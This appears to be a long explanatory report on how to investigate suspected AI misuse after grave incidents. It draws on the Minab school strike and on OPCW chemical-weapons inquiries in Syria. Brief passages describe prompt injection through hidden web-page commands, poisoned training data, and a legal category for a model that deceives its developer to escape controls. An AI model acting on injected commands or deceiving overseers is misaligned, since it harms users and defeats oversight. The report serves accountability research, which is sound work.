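# Investigating suspected misuse of AI systems after serious incidents

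## What an investigation of suspected AI misuse has to establish

When people suspect that an AI system contributed to deaths, an attack or some other grave harm, an investigation has to establish what happened, whether AI played a part and who was responsible. No single institution has that job. International inspectors, journalists, accident investigators, police forces and AI companies all have some claim to it, but their powers and aims differ. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the methods and tools for examining an AI system after an incident as "immature relative to the stakes".

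It is much easier to blame AI for an incident than to check whether the blame is right. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Critics pointed to AI within days, partly because of earlier reports that US forces had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, in another operation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, then cited former military officials and other unnamed sources who blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images. In September, Erfan (2026) published a newsletter headlined *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but its text listed outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside reliance on AI.

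Public databases have done little better. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) is an entry in a news monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. It blames the deaths on a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", but classifies the event as only a hazard, saying that no harm has occurred. Software wrote both statements, and the OECD does not endorse them as its official view. The second is identical to the software's verdict on a news article about Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon. *Incident 1492*, in the AI Incident Database, goes no further than "purportedly" and "reportedly implicated". The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, and AI's role was still unresolved in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*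 (2026).

### The questions, in order

An investigator who wants to do better has six things to find out:

1. Did the harm occur as alleged?
2. Did anyone use an AI system in the events that led to it?
3. Which system was it, and which version?
4. Who operated it, and under what instructions?
5. What did its output contribute to the harm?
6. Was this deliberate misuse, negligent use, malfunction or ordinary human error?

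Each answer depends on the ones above it, and much of the confusion about Minab comes from people unknowingly treating an answer to one question as an answer to a later one. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, its software for combining intelligence data and helping to select targets, to identify top-priority targets in Iran. That is evidence about a campaign of thousands of strikes, and it does not show that Maven was involved in the strike on the Minab school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* makes this point about Maven's Claude-powered functions. Bloomberg later reported, as relayed by EconoTimes, that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If that is correct, it answers the second question but leaves the fifth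 open.

The answers to the third and fourth questions often determine the answers to the others. Developers update their models frequently, sometimes without announcing it, so the model an investigator tests may differ from the one that produced the harm. A model can also receive instructions from several people at once. The developer writes a standing instruction called a system prompt, the business that deploys the model may add its own, the user types a request, and a web page that the model reads may contain hidden commands from a stranger (a "prompt injection"). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how, in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who read only the users' messages would not have found the cause.

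The fifth question is whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a fault in an AI system counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Indirect effects count too, as when a system misreads a scan and the doctor who trusts it makes the wrong diagnosis. The words "concrete form" make the test fairly easy to meet, since an attack that AI help brings forward by a month is arguably a different attack. But the test has a familiar weakness, which is that when two causes were each enough on their own, neither counts as a cause. If outdated records would have put the Minab school on a target list with or without Maven, then Maven's recommendation was not a cause in this sense, even if officers approved the target faster because the software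 had proposed it.

To answer the last question, the investigator needs evidence about the people involved as well as the system. In deliberate misuse, someone meant to do harm and used the system for it. In negligent use, someone relied on the system without the care the situation required. The Commission's draft defines a malfunction as the system failing to perform as intended or as documented. Ordinary human error would have happened without the AI. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed while the humans behind them struggled to keep up. This points away from malfunction and towards negligent use, though the officials were speaking about the war in general. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a model working exactly as designed can still produce a harmful output without any attack, which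 investigators may miss if they expect to find a culprit.

Investigators can sometimes answer the first question with confidence but not the fifth, as an invented case shows. A former employee of a water company changes the chemical dosing at a treatment plant one night, and forty people end up in hospital. Blood tests, water samples and the plant's control records all agree, so within a week investigators know beyond serious doubt what happened. The man's laptop shows that he had been talking to an AI chatbot about dosing controllers, but the company behind the chatbot has since replaced the model, and it deletes conversations after thirty days. The chatbot may have told him how to silence an alarm he hadn't known about, or it may have refused to help, and he read the manual on the manufacturer's website instead. He had also worked with these controllers for six years, and his old password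 still opened them. More work on the blood, the water or the plant can't settle what the chatbot contributed, because only the conversation could have shown that. The investigators can report a deliberate poisoning by a man who had consulted a chatbot, but they would be guessing if they called it an "AI-enabled poisoning".

### Fact-finding, attribution and accountability

Fact-finding means establishing what happened, without necessarily saying who did it. Attribution means naming the person, unit, organisation or state responsible. For legal accountability, a court or another body with authority must then decide whether the named party broke a rule and what should follow. One step can be completed without the next, and governments have sometimes deliberately separated them. In Syria, the international Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, while the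 Joint Investigative Mechanism and later the Investigation and Identification Team investigated who had.

At Minab, attributing the strike to a state was the easier part. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, set out the public evidence that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States among the warring parties is known to operate. This evidence points to a country, but it doesn't identify an officer or show whether software proposed the target.

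"The AI did it" describes at most a causal role. It is not an attribution in this sense, because it doesn't identify anyone who could answer for the act. Computer-forensics researchers also use "attribution" to mean tracing a model's behaviour to a technical cause, such as poisoned training data, but an investigator may do that without learning who poisoned the data. Negligence raises a different problem. What an operator did is a matter of fact, but whether it fell short of proper care depends on a legal or professional standard, which a fact-finding body may have no mandate to apply.

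### How sure an investigator has to be

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty that an investigator or court must reach before stating a finding. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran applied "reasonable grounds to believe", which it described as the general practice of UN investigative bodies. Roughly, this standard is met when there is enough reliable and consistent information for a sensible person to believe that something happened, even if another explanation remains possible. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court requires the same level of belief for an arrest warrant, but a conviction requires a higher standard.

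In English-speaking countries, civil courts settle claims for compensation, generally by asking whether a claim is more likely true than not. Lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a conviction can send someone to prison. EconoTimes reported that a UN mission cited grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. That finding was not a verdict under the criminal standard, so a later acquittal of every officer involved would not contradict it.

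In AI cases, the number of steps in the chain of reasoning matters as much as the standard of proof. If an investigator is 90 per cent sure of each of the first five answers, assuming the earlier ones are right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, just above the civil standard. At 80 per cent a step, it falls to 33 per cent. Courts do not usually multiply in this way. They tend to ask whether a party has proved each element, and theorists of evidence have argued about the discrepancy for decades. But the arithmetic is a good reason not to rely on a single confidence level for a whole report. In an example from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a firm grades its claims separately. It has high confidence that poisoned training data caused the behaviour, medium confidence in the pathway through its own deployment, and low confidence in what outsiders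 had observed, because the model had changed since.

### What counts as a serious incident

Before an investigation can start, somebody has to decide that an event calls for one, and the main definitions disagree about which events do. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if, for instance, someone dies. An event that could plausibly have led to harm, including a near miss, is a hazard.

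Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025), which covers only the most powerful general-purpose models, instead lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Only the fourth requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has since adopted California's definition in its RAISE Act (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

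| Definition | Is actual harm necessary? | How grave? | Is deliberate misuse included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "serious AI incident" | Yes | One death is enough; also serious harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes, counting breaches of fundamental-rights law as harm | Much the same list | Under the draft guidance, only if reasonably foreseeable |
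| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | In three of four categories | Any death or bodily injury after theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights, or after loss of control; otherwise harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Only in certain forms, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon |

The most important difference here is how the definitions treat misuse. Perset and Aranda's OECD definition explicitly includes intentional misuse. The European Commission's draft would exclude incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use" by the people operating the system, so more inventive misuse would be harder to classify as a serious incident. On the facts reported so far, the Minab deaths would fit only the OECD definition, and only if AI did contribute. The AI Act exempts military uses. SB 53 excludes "lawful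 activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and whether the strike was lawful is in dispute.

The OECD and EU definitions, and most of California's, are also somewhat circular in practice, because they apply only once an AI system has led to harm, and whether it did is the fifth question on the list and often the last to be answered. The Commission's draft eases the problem by accepting a likely causal link, so the reporting duty (not yet in force for many high-risk systems) can begin before the investigation ends. Studying near misses would also help, since they leave witnesses and intact equipment, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

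### Access, and who investigates

How far down the list an investigator gets depends largely on what evidence they can see, and there are four possible grounds for access. The party holding the evidence may consent to show it, but can usually withdraw that consent. A court or regulator may have the legal power to demand evidence and punish a refusal, though such powers tend not to reach across national borders and often don't cover state secrets. A contract can give a customer or an outside assessor a right to records, but only those the parties thought of when they signed. An investigator with none of these has to rely on public information.

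Investigators may have access to a model's inner workings, its logs, or only its visible outputs, and the legal basis for their access does not settle which. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the regulator has legal authority but still begins with the outputs and whatever the firm chooses to hand over. Ezell and colleagues see the same gap in public incident databases, which rely on voluntary reports and so usually lack sensitive material such as a model's written reasoning. They want developers and deployers to keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

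Five kinds of investigator might examine suspected AI misuse. International inspectors, modelled on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), examine sites and samples under a treaty and depend heavily on states' consent. Open-source investigators, such as the collective Bellingcat, piece events together from videos, satellite images and public records, and need nobody's permission. Safety boards, best known from aviation, look for causes to prevent a recurrence and leave blame and liability to others. Regulators, police and courts can compel people to hand over evidence and can impose penalties. Developers hold the models and many of the logs, and investigate their own systems or admit outside assessors on agreed terms.

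## International inspectors and the chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons, and almost every country has joined it. Its members fund the OPCW, a permanent organisation in The Hague that employs inspectors. The OPCW has its own laboratory and works with approved laboratories in other countries, but there is no comparable body for AI.

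The best argument for a permanent body is that it can continue an investigation for years. On 1 October 2016 a cylinder of chlorine landed near a cave hospital outside Kafr Zeita, a town in northern Syria then held by the opposition. The OPCW obtained the cylinder six months later and stored it. The Syrian government would not let the organisation's investigators into the country, but in 2024 the investigators took fresh samples from the cylinder and commissioned research that produced a new chemical test for chlorine. The OPCW published their findings in January 2026, after the government that had refused to cooperate had fallen (OPCW, 2026). A newspaper would probably have stopped investigating long before then, and a commission appointed for that one incident would have disbanded.

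Permanence helps in other ways too. The investigators had already examined cylinders from several other attacks, so they knew what such a weapon looks like after it hits the ground. OPCW inspectors also have a baseline, because every member must declare the chemical weapons it holds. The January issue of OPCW's monthly report on Syria, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), records that the organisation had raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014 and regarded only seven as resolved. Inspectors could press Syria on those problems whether or not anyone had reported an attack.

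The investigators come from all five of the OPCW's regional groups, and they have made findings against more than one side in the Syrian war. In 2024 they attributed a mustard gas attack on the town of Marea to Islamic State, an enemy of the Syrian government. They can ask states for information under the Convention, but they can't compel an answer or punish a refusal, and the Syrian government, which they were investigating, refused for most of the war.

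### Four bodies and what each may conclude

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from a 1987 General Assembly resolution, is the oldest of the four bodies involved in Syria. Any UN member can report a suspected use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Secretary-General can then send experts from a roster that governments nominate. In 2013 a team working under this mechanism established that rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The team's mandate did not allow it to say who fired them, but it published the angles at which some of them had arrived, and outsiders used these to draw conclusions about who was responsible. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectorate, so this mechanism would also be responsible for investigating a biological attack planned with the help of AI.

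The Director-General of the OPCW set up the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) in 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks. It determines whether someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who used it. In 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), run by the UN and the OPCW together, to name those responsible in cases where the FFM had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. The JIM attributed at least three chlorine attacks from helicopters to the Syrian government. Russian vetoes ended the JIM in 2017, and in 2018 the OPCW's members voted to create the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) for cases the JIM had not reported on.

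| Body | Created | Question | May it name those responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | 1987 | Did anyone use a chemical, biological or toxin weapon? | Not in its 2013 inquiry in Syria |
| FFM | 2014 | Did anyone use a toxic chemical as a weapon in Syria? | No |
| JIM | 2015, ended 2017 | Who was responsible, where the FFM had found use or likely use? | Yes |
| IIT | 2018 | Who was responsible, in cases the JIM had not reported on? | Yes, but it cannot assign criminal responsibility |

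The IIT can name individuals, units and governments, but it leaves legal accountability to others. The OPCW's member states, not the IIT, make any final finding that Syria broke the Convention. The IIT's files go to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors.

Splitting the work between two teams means that people who did not write the original finding review the evidence again, but it also takes longer. The FFM published its report on Kafr Zeita in January 2022, more than five years after the attack, and the IIT began its own investigation only in March 2024. Since June 2025 a single Office of Special Missions has run both kinds of work, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). That should make the process faster, though it may also weaken the second review.

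### From allegation to laboratory

The Convention allows a member that suspects another of a violation to demand a search of its territory at short notice, known as a challenge inspection. No member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years. In Syria the OPCW relied instead on special missions, which had some freedom to choose their cases. One of them, the IIT, chooses by considering how severe an incident was, how much reliable information already exists and which chemical was involved.

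Investigators then have to decide whether to go to the scene, which requires both permission and reasonable safety. Syria refused the IIT entry until President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The May issue of OPCW's monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), records that OPCW staff had to leave in March 2026 because of threats in the region, even though the government was friendly. Sometimes a visit isn't worthwhile. The IIT never went to Kafr Zeita, partly for security and logistical reasons, but its experts also advised that little would be left to find after so many years and so much damage.

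Inspectors can interview witnesses away from the site of an attack. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) has its interviews transcribed and translated in full afterwards to catch interpreters' mistakes. It does not pay anyone for help, and it does not approach a witness if contact would endanger them. In the Kafr Zeita case it had 53 statements, many of which came from the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission. Two toxicologists who had not worked on the incident then assessed the symptoms, using anonymised accounts from 28 people.

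Physical samples need a chain of custody, which is a record of who held each item, when, and how they kept it unaltered. Each sample carries a code and a tamper-proof seal. At the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands, chemists check both, divide the sample into fresh containers and pack the portions with control samples. A positive control contains a known chemical and a negative control does not. If a laboratory misses the chemical in the positive control or finds one in the negative control, its other results are unreliable. Two designated laboratories receive the portions, check the seals again and analyse the contents independently. This makes it hard for any one laboratory, or its country's government, to dictate the result.

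The OPCW can only vouch for an item from the moment it receives it, and in Syria other people had often collected the evidence. This left a six-month gap for the Kafr Zeita cylinder, so the investigators looked for corroboration. A munitions specialist compared the cylinder with photographs from the morning after the attack and concluded that they showed the same one. The FFM had already linked it to the incident through witnesses and image metadata. A defence lawyer would still attack the gap, but the IIT does not have to meet the criminal standard.

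### Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016

Between 19:00 and 19:40 that evening, lookouts around Kafr Zeita warned of an approaching helicopter. Witnesses heard an impact without a loud explosion, and at least 13 people described a smell like chlorine-based cleaning products. The Al Maghara Hospital, in a cave about 300 metres away, began receiving patients with irritated eyes, coughs and shortness of breath. Nobody died, but the OPCW counted at least 62 people with symptoms consistent with chlorine exposure, of whom at least 35 received hospital treatment. It formally found that the gas injured 35 named people and affected dozens more.

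Other irritant gases cause the same symptoms, so the IIT needed the cylinder to identify the chemical. Its markings showed that a Chinese manufacturer had made it in 2001 to hold 160 kilograms of chlorine. Rust from the neck contained about seven times as much chloride as rust from the body, as a jet of escaping chlorine would produce. The new test measured a compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the fatty acids in this type of paint, and the paint near the neck contained 21 times as much of it as the paint further down. The broken brass valve had turned red-brown within about 15 hours, because chlorine removes the zinc from brass and leaves copper on the surface. In laboratory trials, chlorine gas reproduced the colour within half an hour, while bleach turned the brass black-green and hydrochloric acid had little effect.

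To work out how the cylinder got there, a ballistics expert simulated its impact with rocky ground and found that the bulging at its nose matched a speed of 120 metres per second, at an angle within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the slope. Without air resistance, an object has to fall about 734 metres to reach that speed. The sides of the valley were at most 30 metres high, and a cylinder pushed off the edge would reach only about 24 metres per second, too slow to cause the damage.

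A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulations of drops from aircraft, this time with air resistance. A slow helicopter could have produced the damage from above 800 metres, a fast one from above 550 metres, and a plane from no higher than 150 metres. The plane would have had to fly unusually slowly and head from north-west to south-east, which did not match the paths witnesses described. Twenty witnesses said they had seen or heard a helicopter.

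The IIT also tested several ways in which the government's opponents might have staged the attack:

- They might have brought in an empty commercial cylinder and damaged it. The FFM had found no traces of explosives, and the IIT judged that faking both the damage and the pattern of chemical traces would have taken a highly skilled team.
- They might have reused a cylinder from an earlier attack. But the colour of the valve meant that the exposure to chlorine was recent, and the investigators knew of no earlier chlorine attack nearby that fitted the timing. They dated the colour partly by comparison with a cylinder from a 2018 attack in Saraqib, on which it had visibly changed within 14 days.
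- They might have fired the cylinder from the ground. It had no sign of a rocket motor, and with its metal cradle and fins it was far too wide for any known gun.

The weapon's design was also evidence that Syrian government forces had not been framed. The attack was the first known use of a chlorine cylinder in a cradle with three fins, a type those forces later used repeatedly. Anyone trying to frame them would presumably have copied a weapon they were already known to use.

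The case that a chlorine cylinder fell from a helicopter is therefore strong, but the attribution to the Syrian air force is weaker because it depends more on elimination and testimony. The IIT considered 13 airbases within range. It ruled out six because the opposition held them and had no aircraft, and Aleppo's airport because it was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17 helicopters, the type the team had identified, at only four of the remaining six. One of the four was Khmeimim, Russia's main base in Syria, and Russia also flew Mi-8/17s. The team chose Hama from the four based on witnesses, including at least five of the lookouts, and the judgement of former pilots and military experts. It also had recordings said to be of the pilot talking to Hama's control tower, but it couldn't authenticate them.

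At least one detail in the testimony conflicts with the IIT's own timeline. Fourteen witnesses described a yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the IIT puts sunset at 18:16, more than 40 minutes before the earliest time it gives for the attack. The report does not explain the discrepancy. This does little to weaken the main finding, since a social media alert about the attack appeared at 19:17 and the chemical evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it is a reminder that some of these witnesses were recalling events from several years earlier.

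Syria did not help the IIT until September 2025, when the new government gave it documents. These included flight records from Hama for the day of the attack, which showed no helicopter of the right type taking off at the right time. Experts told the team that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its records. That is plausible, but it means the records are almost no evidence either way. The finding rests mainly on a cylinder, photographs and witnesses, none of which required the suspect's help.

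The IIT concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama had dropped the cylinder while under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit. It named the unit's commander, but only member states can read his name, which is redacted in the public version of the report. It could not establish who had given the order. The team applied the same standard to every part of this conclusion, so a reader has to go through 80 pages to learn that some parts are much better supported than others.

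### The dispute over Douma

The OPCW's most contested investigation concerns Douma, a town near Damascus where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018 while government forces were besieging it. Two gas cylinders were found in residential buildings, one on a rooftop terrace and the other on a bed. The FFM reached the sites two weeks later, after the dead had been buried, and never examined the bodies. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. In keeping with its mandate, it did not say who was responsible.

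Two OPCW inspectors disagreed, and their objections leaked over the following months. Ian Henderson had concluded in an engineering assessment that both cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from the air. The other inspector had helped draft the mission's early findings. He objected that the samples contained only traces of chlorine compounds, which might have come from bleach, and that toxicologists consulted in 2018 had doubted that chlorine explained how the victims died. Both men also said that managers had dropped these doubts from the published reports, and that most of the people who had worked on the ground in Syria had no part in the final version.

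In February 2020, OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias responded by presenting the results of an inquiry into the leaks. He said that Henderson had not been a member of the FFM, which Henderson disputes, and had written his assessment without access to all the evidence. The other inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis took place. Arias also stood by the FFM's conclusion, for which it had consulted three independent engineering experts. That consultation is the point that matters, because Henderson's formal status has no bearing on whether his calculations were right, and the inquiry had examined breaches of confidentiality, not ballistics or chemistry.

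In January 2023 the IIT published its own investigation of Douma, which drew on 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples. The team considered and rejected the theory that someone had staged the attack. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders and killed 43 people, whom it identified by name.

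This is better evidence than the 2019 report, because the IIT used new experts and tested the dissenters' main hypothesis directly. Critics can fairly point out that the IIT belongs to the organisation whose conduct was in question. The Kafr Zeita report shows that government forces were probably using this kind of munition 18 months before Douma, but it is weaker evidence about Douma itself, because the design was well known by 2018 and someone else could have thought to copy it. The OPCW would have been better off publishing the objections, with its answers, alongside the 2019 report. Instead the objections were leaked, and the argument became one about a cover-up.

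### What the finds since Assad's fall confirm

In 2020 the IIT blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, three years after Syria's declared stockpile was destroyed. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) pointed out that this finding implied the government had either hidden some of its sarin or started making it again. At the time, the inspectors had not found any hidden weapons.

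In May 2026 the OPCW reported that its inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at undeclared sites in Syria. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the Security Council that the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta in 2013, according to the UN's meeting summary, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs match those from Ltamenah and from Khan Shaykhun, which was attacked in 2017. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* adds that the inspectors recovered ingredients for sarin along with hexamine, a stabiliser that he describes as a technical signature linking government forces to the attacks on Ghouta and Ltamenah.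 He writes for a Syrian human rights group that has long campaigned on the issue.

These finds confirm that Syria's declaration was false, and they make the sarin findings considerably more convincing. The type of rocket used at Ghouta has turned up in the government's hidden stores, which makes it harder to believe the claim by the Assad government's defenders that rebels made and fired the rockets. But possessing a type of weapon does not prove who used it on a particular day. The finds are also little help in assessing Kafr Zeita or Douma, where the weapon was an industrial chlorine cylinder, which anyone might own.

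Russia's representative told the Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and was rushing to assign blame. An ally of Assad could be expected to say this, but custody is a real problem because the inspectors did not control these sites after the government fell. Syrian reconnaissance teams visited several suspected sites in the north and on the coast before the inspectors did, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could account for them. The new government also has an interest in incriminating the old one. None of this makes it likely that someone planted dozens of bombs, but the inspectors need other evidence besides the bombs.

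The documents may prove more useful, since they could show who made the weapons, when, and where the weapons went. Syria has handed over about 100,000 documents, according to the Syrian state news agency's article *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). Meanwhile, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW has confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs. The bombs are dangerous, but they are also evidence, so the OPCW has been trying to agree with Syria on procedures that address the danger while preserving the evidence.

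### An inspectorate for AI

Several people have proposed an international inspectorate for AI, usually based on nuclear rather than chemical weapons inspectors. In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the authority to inspect systems and require audits. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the following month that he was open to such an agency. The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a body modelled on civil aviation, which would certify how well governments regulate AI and leave those governments to regulate the companies. In 2024 a UN advisory body did not recommend an agency with enforcement powers, but said that states might need one if the risks grew. These proposals are mainly about preventing harm,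 and much less about investigating a particular incident afterwards, as the IIT does.

There is a good case for a standing international body to investigate suspected misuse of AI. National investigators may lack access to a foreign company's records, and other countries may not believe a government that clears its own armed forces. A standing body could train specialists, agree on its methods before anyone has a stake in the result, and keep evidence for years.

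Much of the OPCW's laboratory procedure would also apply to AI investigations. Investigators could seal a copy of a model and its logs by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. They could give identical copies to two laboratories, which is easier than dividing a few grams of soil. They could include models known to produce the behaviour in question, and others known not to, as controls. The laboratories could test rival explanations, for instance by checking whether an older model or an ordinary search engine would have given the attacker the same help.

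The difficulty is getting the evidence. A nerve agent leaves residue at the scene, and chlorine marks paint and brass, whatever the attacker wants. An AI model's operator holds its records, can withhold, edit or delete them, and may routinely discard them within weeks. In the Kafr Zeita case, the closest equivalent to an AI log was the flight records from Hama, which showed no such flight. The IIT could discount them because it had a dented cylinder that must have fallen from several hundred metres. Many AI cases would have no comparable physical evidence, and an investigator who found nothing in the logs could not tell whether the operator was innocent or had deleted the relevant entries. Traces elsewhere, like the laptop in the invented poisoning case, may not resolve that question.

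Toxic chemicals, like AI, have legitimate uses. Chlorine purifies drinking water, for example, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. An important difference is that almost all states agree that using chlorine as a weapon is always wrong, so a finding that it was used this way is also a finding that someone did something forbidden. There is no such agreement about AI. If inspectors established that software had proposed the school in Minab as a target, they would not have shown that anyone broke a rule. An AI inspectorate would have to investigate the AI's causal role in a harm, which is much harder than determining whether a chemical was present.

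Consent would also be a problem, because the states with the most advanced AI would have to agree to inspections of their own companies, and possibly of their armed forces. They would worry about exposing secrets, though an AI body could partly address this by giving member states a confidential version of its findings, as the OPCW does. Inspections would also be expensive. By March 2026, governments had given or pledged €64 million to the OPCW's trust fund for its missions in Syria alone. An AI body with a similar budget could investigate only a few of the gravest incidents.

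The Convention's system of declarations may be the most useful part to copy. Developers could deposit a fingerprint of every model version with the inspectorate before release, and inspectors could later check whether the model a company hands over is the one that was running at the time of the incident. This would help identify which system was involved. It would not recover deleted conversations, so inspectors would also need a rule requiring operators to keep their logs and a way to detect violations.

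## Open-source investigators who need no permission

Journalists, human rights groups and researchers who work from public material can investigate without the treaty and budget that an international inspectorate needs, or the invitation it usually needs. A government under suspicion can't stop them by refusing a visa.

Open-source investigators can also start at once. The journalist Nilo Tabrizy began checking footage of the Minab school within hours of the strike. Two days later, in New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), she explained how she had located the building and how colleagues had exposed two false stories about who hit it. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission took more than five years to report on Kafr Zeita, though it had much more to prove. Speed matters because a false story is hard to correct after five years.

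Open-source groups can also cover far more cases than an inspectorate that spends years on a single gas cylinder. By June 2026, Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian harm in war, had tracked 1,000 incidents in 14 countries for the 40-day war with Iran alone.

The best argument for open-source investigators may be that they show their evidence. A reader who doubts a location can open the same satellite image and compare the trees, whereas readers of an official inquiry often have to trust findings they can't check. According to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026), the Associated Press drew this contrast five months after the Minab strike, noting that Airwars had published the names and ages of the dead while the Pentagon had published no findings.

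### Where, when and with what

An investigator who finds a video of an attack first checks whether it is old. Tabrizy took screenshots from several points in the Minab video and ran reverse image searches on Google, Bing and Yandex, which turned up no copy from before the day of the strike. A source had told her which street the school was on, so she followed it in Google Earth and OpenStreetMap for about half an hour, looking for a building whose outline and surrounding trees matched the video. Two other researchers independently reached the same coordinates. Investigators can also estimate the time of day by comparing the shadows in a video with the position of the sun at that place and date.

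Satellite images from different days narrow down when something happened. If a building is standing in Monday's image and in ruins in Wednesday's, it was destroyed within those two days. Older images can show what a place used to be. In *Who Bombed Girls' School in Iran?*, Tabrizy told Democracy Now! that a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring naval base since at least 2016.

The methods work best in combination, as the UN Panel of Experts on Libya showed in its *Final report* (2021). While monitoring the arms embargo on Libya, the Panel followed a cargo ship called the *Ana*. A satellite image from February 2020 showed the ship unloading at the port of Misrata behind a wall of containers. At 05:46 on 18 March, the *Ana*'s tracking signal stopped in Istanbul. Nine minutes later, a new signal from the same berth identified a passenger ship called *Pray*, with exactly the same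 length and a registration number that had never belonged to any vessel. A ship-spotter's photograph from two days earlier showed the name "Pray" already painted on the *Ana*'s hull.

Investigators identify a munition by comparing its shape, dimensions and markings with known types. Markings can also show when it was made. In fighting positions that Russian mercenaries had abandoned near Tarhuna, the Panel recorded rifle ammunition from a batch made in November 2019, so it must have been brought to Libya after that, in breach of an embargo dating from 2011. The maker's name is weaker evidence, because weapons change hands, and the Panel warned readers not to assume that the country of manufacture had broken the embargo. Sometimes the images are too poor to identify a weapon. After explosions killed 17 civilians in Qasr Bin Ghashir, south of Tripoli, in June 2020, the Panel had pictures that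 proved heavy bombardment, but it could not tell from them what the weapons were or where they came from.

Counting the dead is slower. When an Iranian prosecutor announced a list of 156 people killed at Minab, Airwars (2026) did not count a name on a government official's word alone. Its researchers looked for each person in independent sources and rebuilt family trees, linking siblings to each other and children to parents who had also died. They first matched 152 of the 156 names. By October they had named at least 157 dead, although an older paragraph in the same entry still gave 152.

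### Saving evidence for a court

Online evidence disappears. Graphic videos may be the best proof of a crime, but they are among the most likely to be removed because they break platforms' rules. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) explains how to save such material so that lawyers can use it years later. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center developed it through more than 150 consultations. It isn't law, and each court still applies its own rules of evidence.

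For material that may go to court, the Protocol sets a minimum of three things to save:

- the web address;
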